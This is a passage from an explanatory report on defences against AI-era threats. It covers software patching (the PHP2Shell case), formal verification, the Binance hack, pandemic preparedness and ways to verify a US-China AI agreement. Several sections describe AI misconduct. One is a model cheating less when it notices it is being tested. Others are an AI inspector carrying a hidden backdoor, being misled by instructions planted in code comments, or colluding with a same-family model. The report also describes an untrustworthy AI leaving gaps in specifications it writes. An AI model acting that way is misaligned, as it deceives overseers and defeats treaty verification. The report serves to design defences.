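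Patches also help attackers, who can quickly find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. In July 2026, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber used AI to find a way to take over websites built with WordPress. Pixee (2026), which sells security tools, puts the cost at about $25, while brokers pay up to half a million dollars for this kind of flaw. Another firm reproduced part of the attack within minutes of the announcement. According to Searchlight Cyber, criminals were using the attack less than two days after the patch came out.

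WordPress could respond quickly because it can force updates. It pushed the patch to what Searchlight estimates are more than 500 million sites, without waiting for each owner to act. Most software can't be updated this way. Hospitals and factories often have good reason to refuse forced updates, since an update that crashes a ventilator or a production line can do more harm than the flaw it fixes.

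### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on other people's servers. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays for much of PHP's upkeep, explains in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while repairing something else.

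The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a drawback. One would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The team made decisions by consensus, nobody had shown that an attacker could exploit the flaw in practice, and the work stalled for months in what the Foundation calls a structural failure.

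AI helped end the argument by showing that the danger was real. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that the company otherwise restricts. The security firm Calif began an audit under the programme on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. Repairing it then became the Foundation's first priority.

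The maintainers gave the patch to large hosting companies in advance and planned to publish it on 22 October. On 20 October the flaws' identifying numbers leaked. Five hours later Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working, and the next morning a software distributor released the fix early, which let attackers study it. The Foundation brought its own release forward by a day.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
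|---|---|---|
| First signs of the flaw to a working attack | 2024 to 11 August 2026 | About two years |
| Start of Calif's audit to a working attack | 30 July to 11 August | 12 days |
| Working attack to public patch | 11 August to 21 October | 71 days |
| Leak to public patch | 20 October to 21 October | About 23 hours |
| Public patch to installation everywhere | From 21 October | Unlikely ever to finish |

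People still had to do much of the work during those 71 days. The Foundation uses AI to check reports and group duplicates, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. AI also added to their work. Between July and mid-October the team worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and published 15 real flaws.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. On the day of the release, many operators were still trying to work out whether they ran PHP and where to get the patch, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a scan that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of which ran versions too old to get updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about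 half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. PHP also runs in devices that few people think of as computers. Security analyst Adrian Sanabria gives the example of a 12-year-old home router.

Yet no wave of break-ins followed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made attempts as early as 17 October, four days before the patch, and that activity grew soon after the release. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) counts 1,187 internet addresses that had tried the attack by 25 October, but no public version of it worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

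Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both the advance sharing of patches and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. That luck would not hold against a stronger opponent. Calif had a working attack in August, and a more capable AI might have written one from the public patch in an hour, exposing millions of unpatched servers.

### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification can give more assurance than patching flaws one at a time, which never shows that none are left. An engineer writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must and must not do, and then proves that the code meets it in every possible case. For a payment system, the proof would cover every possible transfer, including those that nobody thought to try in a test of a million.

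Engineers have kept formal verification for small, critical programs because it takes so much labour. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years to verify. At that rate, ten million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years. A company with AI equivalent to 100,000 skilled workers could supply that much labour in about three months, if the work divided neatly. AI that can solve famous problems in mathematics should be good at such proofs.

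Formal verification is also one of the few kinds of work that people can accept from an AI whose motives they doubt, because a small, well-tested program can check each step of a proof.

A proof can miss flaws if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected Wi-Fi network was secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack that tricked a device into reinstalling a key it had already used. The proofs were correct but did not model when a device should install a key. An untrustworthy AI could exploit the same weakness by deliberately leaving something out of a specification it writes, so people have to read specifications carefully even if they never look at the proofs.

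A proof also does not establish that the people using the system are who they seem to be. If the specification lets an authorised engineer's computer move money, a verified program will move it for a thief who controls that computer.

### When the defender's own AI helps the attacker

Thieves used this kind of route into Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. They compromised two engineers' computers with a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer to steal $6.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The operation had begun in June. Binance detected the theft and tried to lock its systems, but the thieves were still taking money almost four hours after they started. The FBI blamed North Korea.

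Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, lists Binance's internal AI tool among the steps in the hack, along with the interview and a tampered developer tool. An expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* treats this as a general danger of AI in the workplace.

An AI assistant is most useful when it can read a company's code, search its documents and run commands, but this access also makes it dangerous. A thief who takes over an employee's account can ask the assistant to do all of this without knowing where anything is stored. A thief without an account may be able to hide instructions in a document that the assistant will read. In both cases, even a well-aligned assistant could do harm, because it would treat the thief's instructions as legitimate.

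Binance responded in part by spending more on AI that detects attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. That may well be sensible, but a detector that can see everything is also a valuable target for attackers. The risk would be much larger with an early transformative AI that patches software for thousands of companies, since whoever controlled it could reach all of them. Companies can limit the damage by giving each copy of an AI access only to the system it is repairing and by requiring a person to approve any large payment, though these precautions slow the work down.

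### Preparing for a biological attack

Somebody with a powerful AI might design a disease that spreads more easily than any natural one, kills more people, or takes longer to cause symptoms. Defenders can't immunize people overnight the way they can patch software, so they have to detect the disease early and keep people from breathing it in until they can make them immune.

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have the same strange symptoms, which can take far too long. HIV had been spreading among people for decades before doctors first described AIDS in 1981. Metagenomic sequencing offers a faster way. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or a batch of nasal swabs, instead of testing for known diseases, and software looks for sequences that are becoming more common or seem to be engineered.

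Suppose infections double every three days. A detection system that raises the alarm when one person in 1,000 has caught the disease gives about ten more days of warning than one that needs one in 100, since a tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings. AI could improve the software quickly, but it can only analyse samples that have been collected, so cities need the machines, chemicals and staff in place before an outbreak.

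Ten days of warning helps little if people have no protective equipment. In March 2020, US health officials estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion N95 masks in a year of severe pandemic, but the national stockpile held about 1% of that. Factories could not quickly make up the shortfall because the machines that make the fine filter material take months to build.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, described a plan to avoid repeating this. Its four parts are protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, early detection, and medical treatments. The main idea is that defenders don't have to match the sophistication of the pathogen. Even a cleverly designed microbe has to get into a person's body, and it is too small to carry much protection against filters, heat, ultraviolet light or poisons.

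The equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask with filters. Snyder-Beattie says one costs about $10, keeps for 20 years in storage, and can be used continuously for six months without a new filter. At that price, masks for 50 million essential workers would cost $500 million, or $25 million a year over their storage life. A mask for each of the world's roughly eight billion people would cost $80 billion, or $4 billion a year. These sums exclude warehouses, delivery and making sure the masks fit, but rich countries could afford even several times as much. Snyder-Beattie thinks the plan is cheap enough that people could prepare much of it without government support.

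People have to take masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need clean air indoors. Ordinary filters and fans remove many particles. Snyder-Beattie also favours filling rooms with a thin vapour of propylene glycol, which is used in smoke machines and kills airborne microbes. Industry already makes enough of it to treat the indoor spaces that would need it.

Hospitals have long used ultraviolet light to kill germs, but the usual kind can injure skin and eyes. Far-UVC light, a newer method, has a shorter wavelength, typically 222 nanometres, and hardly gets past the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears on the eye, so it might be safe to leave on while people are in the room. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested how well it worked against airborne bacteria in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*. They released bacteria continuously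 into the chamber and switched on five ceiling lamps. The amount of live bacteria in the air fell by 98.4%, the same effect as replacing all the air in the room 184 times an hour.

Results from a test chamber may not hold in a crowded classroom, where conditions are more complex. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs, and there is little evidence yet about exposure over many years. If the early period is short, the bigger obstacle is the time needed to manufacture the lamps and have electricians install them in each building.

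Vaccines show most clearly what AI can and cannot speed up. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus around 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine two days later, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, and US regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared. It took about another year before half the world's people were fully vaccinated with any COVID-19 vaccine.

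AI could help with other stages, such as choosing doses or planning factories. It might also design vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance, so that trials could begin before anyone needed them. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to have a new vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat. But trials take time because researchers have to wait to see who falls ill, and a fast-spreading disease could do enormous damage in 100 days. Masks and clean air would have to keep people alive and essential services running until a vaccine was ready.

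AI can quickly design vaccines, detection software and perhaps better filters, but people have to build masks, lamps, sequencing machines and vaccine factories before an attack. The cheapest of these need no new AI, and a government could buy them now. However, masks and air cleaning would do nothing for crops or livestock, and little against a disease spread by food or insect bites.

### Covering every gap

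The main objection is that defenders have a harder job than attackers. They have to protect every route, while an attacker needs only one. They also have to obey the law and persuade millions of people to install protections. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), arguing that people with a helpful AI would hesitate to take drastic action that a rogue AI would take readily.

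The law limits what governments can do to secure privately owned computers. In 2021 the FBI got court permission to remove criminals' access tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States. It did not patch the flaws that had let the criminals in, so the owners still had to do that. A government AI able to repair every router in the country might have no legal right to touch most of them, let alone those abroad.

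It is less clear that more AI on both sides favours the attacker. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in contests over software flaws, growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and fix each one with probability d. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is:

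100 × a × (1 − d)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with the same tools. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers will on average have nine they can use because defenders missed them. At 50% the number rises to 25, because attackers know about many more flaws and defenders still miss half. At 90% it falls back to nine, and at 99% to about one. Defence eventually improves because the number of flaws is limited, so defenders who find nearly all of them leave very few for attackers to use.

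If the flaws are independent and both sides find 99% of them, there is still a 63% chance that attackers can use at least one. The objection is about this remaining risk, which matters most if a single flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe. Defenders can design systems so that one flaw isn't enough, for example by putting several unrelated barriers between the internet and a power station's controls.

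Defenders also have advantages that the model leaves out when it gives both sides the same tools. Developers can give defenders access to a new AI system first, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. If defenders find 99% of the flaws while attackers with an older system find only half, the chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw falls from 63% to 39%. Governments and companies also own far more compute than a rogue AI could steal in its first weeks, although this helps only if they use a good part of it for defence.

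Defenders' greatest advantage may be that they control the systems. They can read private code, set traps, force updates and rebuild a program from scratch. They can also switch systems off, as the owners of hundreds of websites did on the day of the PHP release. An attacker has to work from outside and risks discovery with every attempt.

These advantages help only the defenders who use them. In the model, d counts only flaws that somebody has fixed, so it is zero on a machine whose owner never installs patches. A six-month head start is plenty for WordPress, which can send a repair to hundreds of millions of sites in days, but it doesn't help a 12-year-old router that no longer gets updates. The only way to secure that router is to persuade its owner to replace it.

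## Verifying international agreements on AI, and what AI adds to the inspectors

Defences such as patches and masks protect people from an AI that somebody has already built. An international agreement could stop rivals from building it, at least for a time, but only if each government could tell whether the others were complying. A government that holds back alone may lose its lead. Verification means checking compliance without having to trust the other parties, and no two countries have yet done it for AI.

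Suppose the United States and China agree not to train AI beyond a certain level until both are satisfied that it would be safe. Each country's inspectors would need to know where the other's AI chips are, what those chips are running, and whether the other has a hidden project. Even inspectors who understood everything happening in every declared data centre would fail if another hundred thousand chips were running in a disused mine.

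*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on the AI work a country declares and checks for work it does not. For declared work, inspectors have to check that the country's models came from the training it describes and have the required properties, such as a low score on a test of how much they would help someone make a biological weapon. For undeclared work, inspectors have to account for the computing time of every known data centre and look for unknown ones. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not affect most small businesses and university research. Baker and colleagues warn that a country can obey a technical rule without being safe. For instance, a limit on the size of training runs does not prevent a country from training a dangerous model just below the limit.

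### Why inspectors would count chips

Inspectors can track chips much more easily than ideas. An important idea in AI may fit on a few pages. A researcher can memorise it and explain it to colleagues abroad, and no inspector could prove that a laboratory doesn't know it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that chips make a good checkpoint because AI developers need computing power, and will rely on it more as AI's abilities widen. Only a few companies, including NVIDIA in the United States and Huawei in China, can design leading AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Most of the chips go to enormous data centres, some of which use a whole power station's output.

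A rule about chips also gives inspectors a number to check. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention two limits from regulatory proposals: 10^20 operations per second for a group of chips, and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A group of chips running constantly at the first limit would reach the second in about 28 hours. A secret group a thousandth as fast would need more than three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limits as better algorithms got more from each chip.

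### Finding them

Sales records are the easiest place to start. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide register of chips, a record of each change of owner, and checks on buyers like those that banks make on new customers. Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart say such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at splitting one training run across many sites, none of which has to be very large.

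A chip could also help to prove its location. Servers in known places would send it encrypted questions and time the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could put the key in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart expect chips would need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on this method.

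Records are least reliable for chips that have already changed hands. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports by six news outlets that together suggest tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips were smuggled in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers bound for China that contained 2,400 NVIDIA H100 chips.

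Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that chip smuggling could ruin an agreement that both the American and Chinese governments want (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, July 2026). If the Chinese government doesn't know where the smuggled chips are, it can't show them to American inspectors, who will suspect that it is hiding them. Kokotajlo wants each government to be able to find its own chips. Epoch AI's open database, which estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures, would help a little. Inspectors could compare those estimates with the declared total to learn roughly how many chips were missing, but not where to look.

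### What each method can catch

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The table adds the registers and inspections.

| Method | What it could detect | How a country could cheat | How ready it is |
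|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Missing or diverted chips | Smuggle chips before the register starts, or use false buyers | Could start with existing sales records |
| Inspections and cameras | Chips leaving declared sites | Keep chips at undeclared sites | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Security features in chips | A chip's location and the work it does | Steal its key, or have the maker build in a secret weakness | Some are common, but none is proven against a determined state |
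| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match declared work | Send data around the tap, or corrupt it | Parts exist, but the full system needs building and testing |
| Sensors and re-running of work | Computing time that nobody has explained | Design code or data to fool the check | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything the staff know about | Employ few people, and loyal ones | Nearly ready |
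| Interviews | Stories that conflict | Rehearse the answers | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Secrecy and decoys | Already in use |

According to Baker and colleagues, the layers are largely independent, and each could verify compliance alone if it were complete. But inspectors can attach taps and sensors only to data centres they know about, so only the registers, spies and informers help against a hidden site.

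A secret project with thousands of chips needs engineers, electricians, guards and drivers, any of whom might reveal it, but it could take years for one of them to do so. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but the first senior scientist from the programme to tell them about it, Vladimir Pasechnik, didn't defect until 1989. A secret AI project could get by with a much smaller staff, and early transformative AI would shrink it further by doing most of the research. AI could therefore weaken verification that relies on human sources while improving technical verification.

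### Checking work without reading it

Inspectors could learn a lot about how a data centre is used by accounting for its chip-hours. Reading everything in it would be the easiest check, but would give them the owner's models and its customers' private messages. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 70 million went on serving customers, two million remain. A forbidden training run that takes 20 million can't have happened there that month. It could happen over ten months at two million a month, so the inspectors have to keep a running total.

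Inspectors could check the declared hours by repeating a small random sample of the work on secure computers and comparing the results. If they repeat one computation in every 1,000, they will probably miss a single false record, but a cheat with 5,000 false records has less than a 1% chance of avoiding detection.

The cheat must also be unable to change the records afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that carries information into or out of the cluster. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, short strings that work like fingerprints. Changing one letter of the traffic changes its hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the traffic. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the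 owner has to produce the traffic that matches them.

In the system MIRI's Cankaya describes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the owner then puts the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers there check it against the hashes, repeat the calculation, and look for forbidden uses. If the sample passes, the inspectors learn only that it passed.

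Rival governments verifying an AI agreement would not trust each other's computers. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without adding any parts, and that the change is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and Cankaya reports that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

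Under the proposed solution, each government brings its own computers and a third party brings another set. All the computers receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless they all produce the same one. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of two glass fibres fused together. Heavy calculations can run on chips that nobody trusts, because a small secure computer gives them the question without the answer that the owner declared, so a corrupted chip can't just repeat it.

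Cankaya assumes that a cheat wants to remain hidden, which makes the inspectors' job easier because they need to catch it only once. A government has no reason to cheat if:

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a government values the gain from breaking an agreement at 100 and the penalty for getting caught at 200, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching it to deter it. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals might value the gain so highly that no penalty would deter it. Inspectors would then have to find its project early enough for somebody to stop it.

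Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder check that needs no access to code. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are mostly short text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but limit their link to the outside to, say, ten megabytes a second. At that speed, sending one full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours, at one byte per parameter, whereas ordinary training needs an update every few seconds. Cheaters could compress the updates or send them less often, but there is little evidence about how well that works for the largest models.

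Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, although more physical access could often make up for missing technology. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Cankaya wants a system that people can assemble from ordinary parts and deploy within weeks or months, but the design is still a draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to find its mistakes.

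### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

The most detailed public attempt to put these pieces together is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends the course of events it describes, called Plan A, but does not predict it. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises its inspection scheme in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments first take joint control of new chips by placing auditors in the factories and allowing sales only to licensed customers. They then trace existing chips through the sellers' records and move them to licensed data centres. Each country's auditors can visit the other's data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Alexander says this equipment would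 take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the first batch would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Plan A also requires companies to publish what happens in their research data centres in real time. Kokotajlo thinks auditors who came once a month could miss a lot. A company might race ahead between visits, or disguise work on a more powerful AI as harmless safety research, a disguise only an expert would see through. If the logs were public, experts at rival companies would be checking them too.

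*Plan A* estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes the worst case for the other 1.5%, that China has hidden them for a secret military project. *Additional Research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, makes the estimate more carefully. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the rules competently, the post gives an 80% chance that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds them.

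That is a small share of the world's compute but a very large computer. It could carry out about 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second, fifteen times the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, and would pass 10^25 FLOP in under two hours. If the chips really were H100s, they would need around two gigawatts of electricity, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, though newer chips would need less. In one case worked out for the scenario, China hides its project beneath a hydroelectric dam.

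They think such a project would still need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A reply on their behalf in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* says that progress in AI depends heavily on compute, and that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the agreement. It would also struggle to use the best legal AIs for research, because licensed data centres would monitor what customers asked the AIs to do. And under Plan A, legal AI improves mainly through additional chips, which a hidden project could not copy from another country the way it could steal a better algorithm.

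The answer depends on how closely progress follows compute. Suppose a leading company would have needed one more year to reach superintelligence. If the speed of research were proportional to compute, a project with a thirtieth of the company's compute would need 30 years. If speed grew only with the square root of compute, it would need about five and a half. The authors use a more elaborate model, but it is subject to the same uncertainty. Their best guess is that a hidden project would have about a 10% chance of building AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040. They put the chance that the agreement itself would collapse or badly weaken by then at around 50%.

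Kokotajlo replies to anyone who thinks a hidden project would be faster that if it could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, today's leading companies could probably do so in a few months, and a world without any agreement would be even more dangerous than it looks. This is a good argument for preferring an agreement to a race, but it doesn't show that a hidden project would be slower.

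*Additional Research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. It also says that such projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts deep into an intelligence explosion. This complicates any plan to build verification with early transformative AI, because by the time AI could help design the equipment, a government might already have copied that AI to a secret site, where it could work on its own successor.

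Some readers of the scenario object that counting chips would not be enough. One argues in the discussion of *AI 2040* that researchers could discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Plan A tries to slow such discoveries but doesn't forbid researchers from sharing them. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, points out that China could benefit from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States in the meantime. That is right if China faces no penalty for being caught, but Plan A tries to create one by giving each country a way to disable the other's new chips.

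Another complaint on the same blog is that constant monitoring of all compute by the American and Chinese governments would be at least as frightening as superintelligence. Baker and colleagues take a milder form of this worry seriously, and recommend limiting the system to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any action against a suspected cheat.

### What AI could do for the inspectors

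Early AI looks suited to several of the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list. It could compare a scan of a chip with its intended design across billions of parts, work out from network traffic whether a data centre ran only the program its operator declared, and find code or data written to fool a check that repeats a calculation. AI could also attack proposed verification systems on behalf of both governments, which would find more of the weaknesses before anyone relied on the systems.

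Network taps are especially well suited to formal verification because their job is simple. An AI could design the circuit and prove that it sends out nothing except the correct hashes, and both governments could check the proof. But the proof would cover only the design. The governments would still have to check whether the factory had built that design, then ship the taps, guard them and install them in hundreds of buildings. AI would speed up those steps much less than the design work.

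AI would also help with the volume of records. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even with sparse sampling. If it screened one million and raised a false alarm once in every 100,000, there would be ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, each of which might look like a treaty violation. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Inspectors can't treat every mismatch as cheating, because the agreement would soon collapse, or excuse them all, because a real cheat could then claim a malfunction. AI could investigate each alarm within minutes and leave people only the cases it can't explain.

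Inspectors could also use AI to look for evidence outside data centres, by comparing satellite pictures, electricity use, shipping records, company accounts and job advertisements across a whole country. AI might notice, for example, that a small town's power station had become much busier though no new factory had opened there. This would make a secret project harder to hide, but AI could also help the project produce convincing false records.

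Saved records become more useful to inspectors over time, because the owner has to keep the traffic that matches each hash and inspectors can re-examine it as their software improves. Someone who cheats in 2028 would therefore also have to escape detection by the AI of 2035. Few other protections improve automatically as AI improves. Re-examining records helps most with slow violations, since proof found after somebody has built a superintelligence is no help.

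### An inspector that can keep a secret

Whether some work violates an agreement depends on its purpose. Safety researchers and people trying to build a more powerful AI might run similar experiments, and a cheat would choose ones that looked innocent. An expert could often tell the difference by reading the code and notes. But a human expert would remember what they read, and no company wants a rival country's expert to learn its best ideas.

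Cryptography can solve simple versions of this problem. In a standard example, two millionaires find out who is richer without either learning how much the other has. This works because their question has an exact mathematical form, but nobody can write a formula for whether a project is dangerous research in disguise. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues suggested in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025) that a capable AI model could act as the trusted go-between. The model would keep no memory of what it saw, and its inputs, outputs and information flows would be strictly limited.

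Under a treaty, the company would load its code, notes and training records into the sealed room, and an AI inspector would check them against the rules. It would report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and guards would then wipe the machine. Scher and Thiergart think such an inspector would be very useful because it could check complicated properties without revealing anything else, but they say this depends on favourable developments in AI.

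Short answers limit what a dishonest inspector could leak. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is eight billion times larger, so nobody could steal it this way. But ideas take much less data to convey, and four answers would be enough for a corrupt inspector to reveal which of 16 possible secret training methods a company is using. The two governments would therefore have to limit the number of questions and agree on them in advance, so that nobody could choose questions to pass on a secret.

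### Why both governments have to trust it

The company and its government need to know that the AI inspector won't leak secrets, and isolating it can provide much of that assurance. The other government needs to know that the inspector won't overlook violations, which is harder to ensure. Whoever trains the inspector could teach it to approve any project whose notes contain a certain phrase. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can hide a backdoor in a model so that nobody can feasibly find it by testing the model's answers.

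Even an honest AI inspector could be misled, because the company it is checking writes everything it reads. The company could hide instructions to the inspector in its code comments. It could also test descriptions on a copy of the inspector until one passed. Keeping the inspector's details secret would make this testing harder, but both governments want to examine those details before they trust it.

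The governments could build the inspector together. They would choose the training data and code jointly, record hashes of both, and train the model in a data centre that both governments guard. Each could later repeat parts of the training and check that it gets the same result. This would show that nobody had swapped the model, but either side could still have slipped in a few training examples that teach it to ignore a particular way of cheating. The third party could choose some of the data, and specialists from both countries could search the rest for such examples.

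Alternatively, each government could bring its own AI inspector, as Cankaya proposes for the computers in the sealed room. Computers that repeat the same calculation should give identical answers, so any difference is a sign of trouble, but two honest AIs could easily disagree about what a project was for. The American inspector might also lean towards finding violations in China, and the Chinese one towards excusing them, which would leave the third party's inspector to decide most of the difficult cases. The governments would need to agree beforehand on what to do when the inspectors disagree, such as holding a series of closer inspections that each reveal slightly more.

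Joint tests of the inspector would give better evidence than either government's assurances. Each side could mix invented violations with ordinary records and count how many the inspector caught. If it caught 300 out of 300, the governments could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. The result would be much weaker evidence about tricks that neither side thought of. Recent models are also good at noticing tests, and Fable 5.2 cheated far less when told it was being tested. An AI inspector might also behave better when it notices a test, so the invented records would have to be indistinguishable from real ones.

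The AI inspector could also have aims that neither government intended. If it came from the same family of models as the AI it was inspecting, both might prefer a more powerful successor, and the inspector could approve one that broke the rules. Scher and Thiergart thought that a few years of serious research could probably make current AI follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break a treaty. They expected this to be much harder with more capable AI, for which it would resemble the whole alignment problem. The safest AI inspector for an agreement that has to restrain the builders of superintelligence is therefore a fairly weak one that handles narrow questions, with people investigating whatever it flags.

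### How far the United States and China had got

By December 2026 the United States and China had begun to talk about AI but had announced no verification system. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

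US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this. Compliance would also be very difficult to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but would have to examine a drone's software and the army's orders to learn whether a person had approved a strike.

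The incident channel is a more practical start, since a government could use it to explain a suspicious event before its rival assumed the worst. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It took them until 1987 to sign a nuclear arms treaty that let each side inspect the other's missile sites.

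## Stronger institutions: AI for forecasting, negotiation and oversight

Governments may have only a year or two to decide what to do about superintelligence, and early AI could help them decide faster and better.

Suppose a company asks its government for permission to train an AI that it expects to be superintelligent. Officials have to estimate how likely the AI is to be misaligned and find out how close foreign rivals are to building their own. They then have to agree on an answer with the company, the legislature and perhaps other countries. If training goes ahead, somebody has to inspect the company's work and take the company to court if it breaks the rules. AI is already good at parts of the fact-finding but has much less of a record in diplomacy or enforcement.

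### How well AI predicts events

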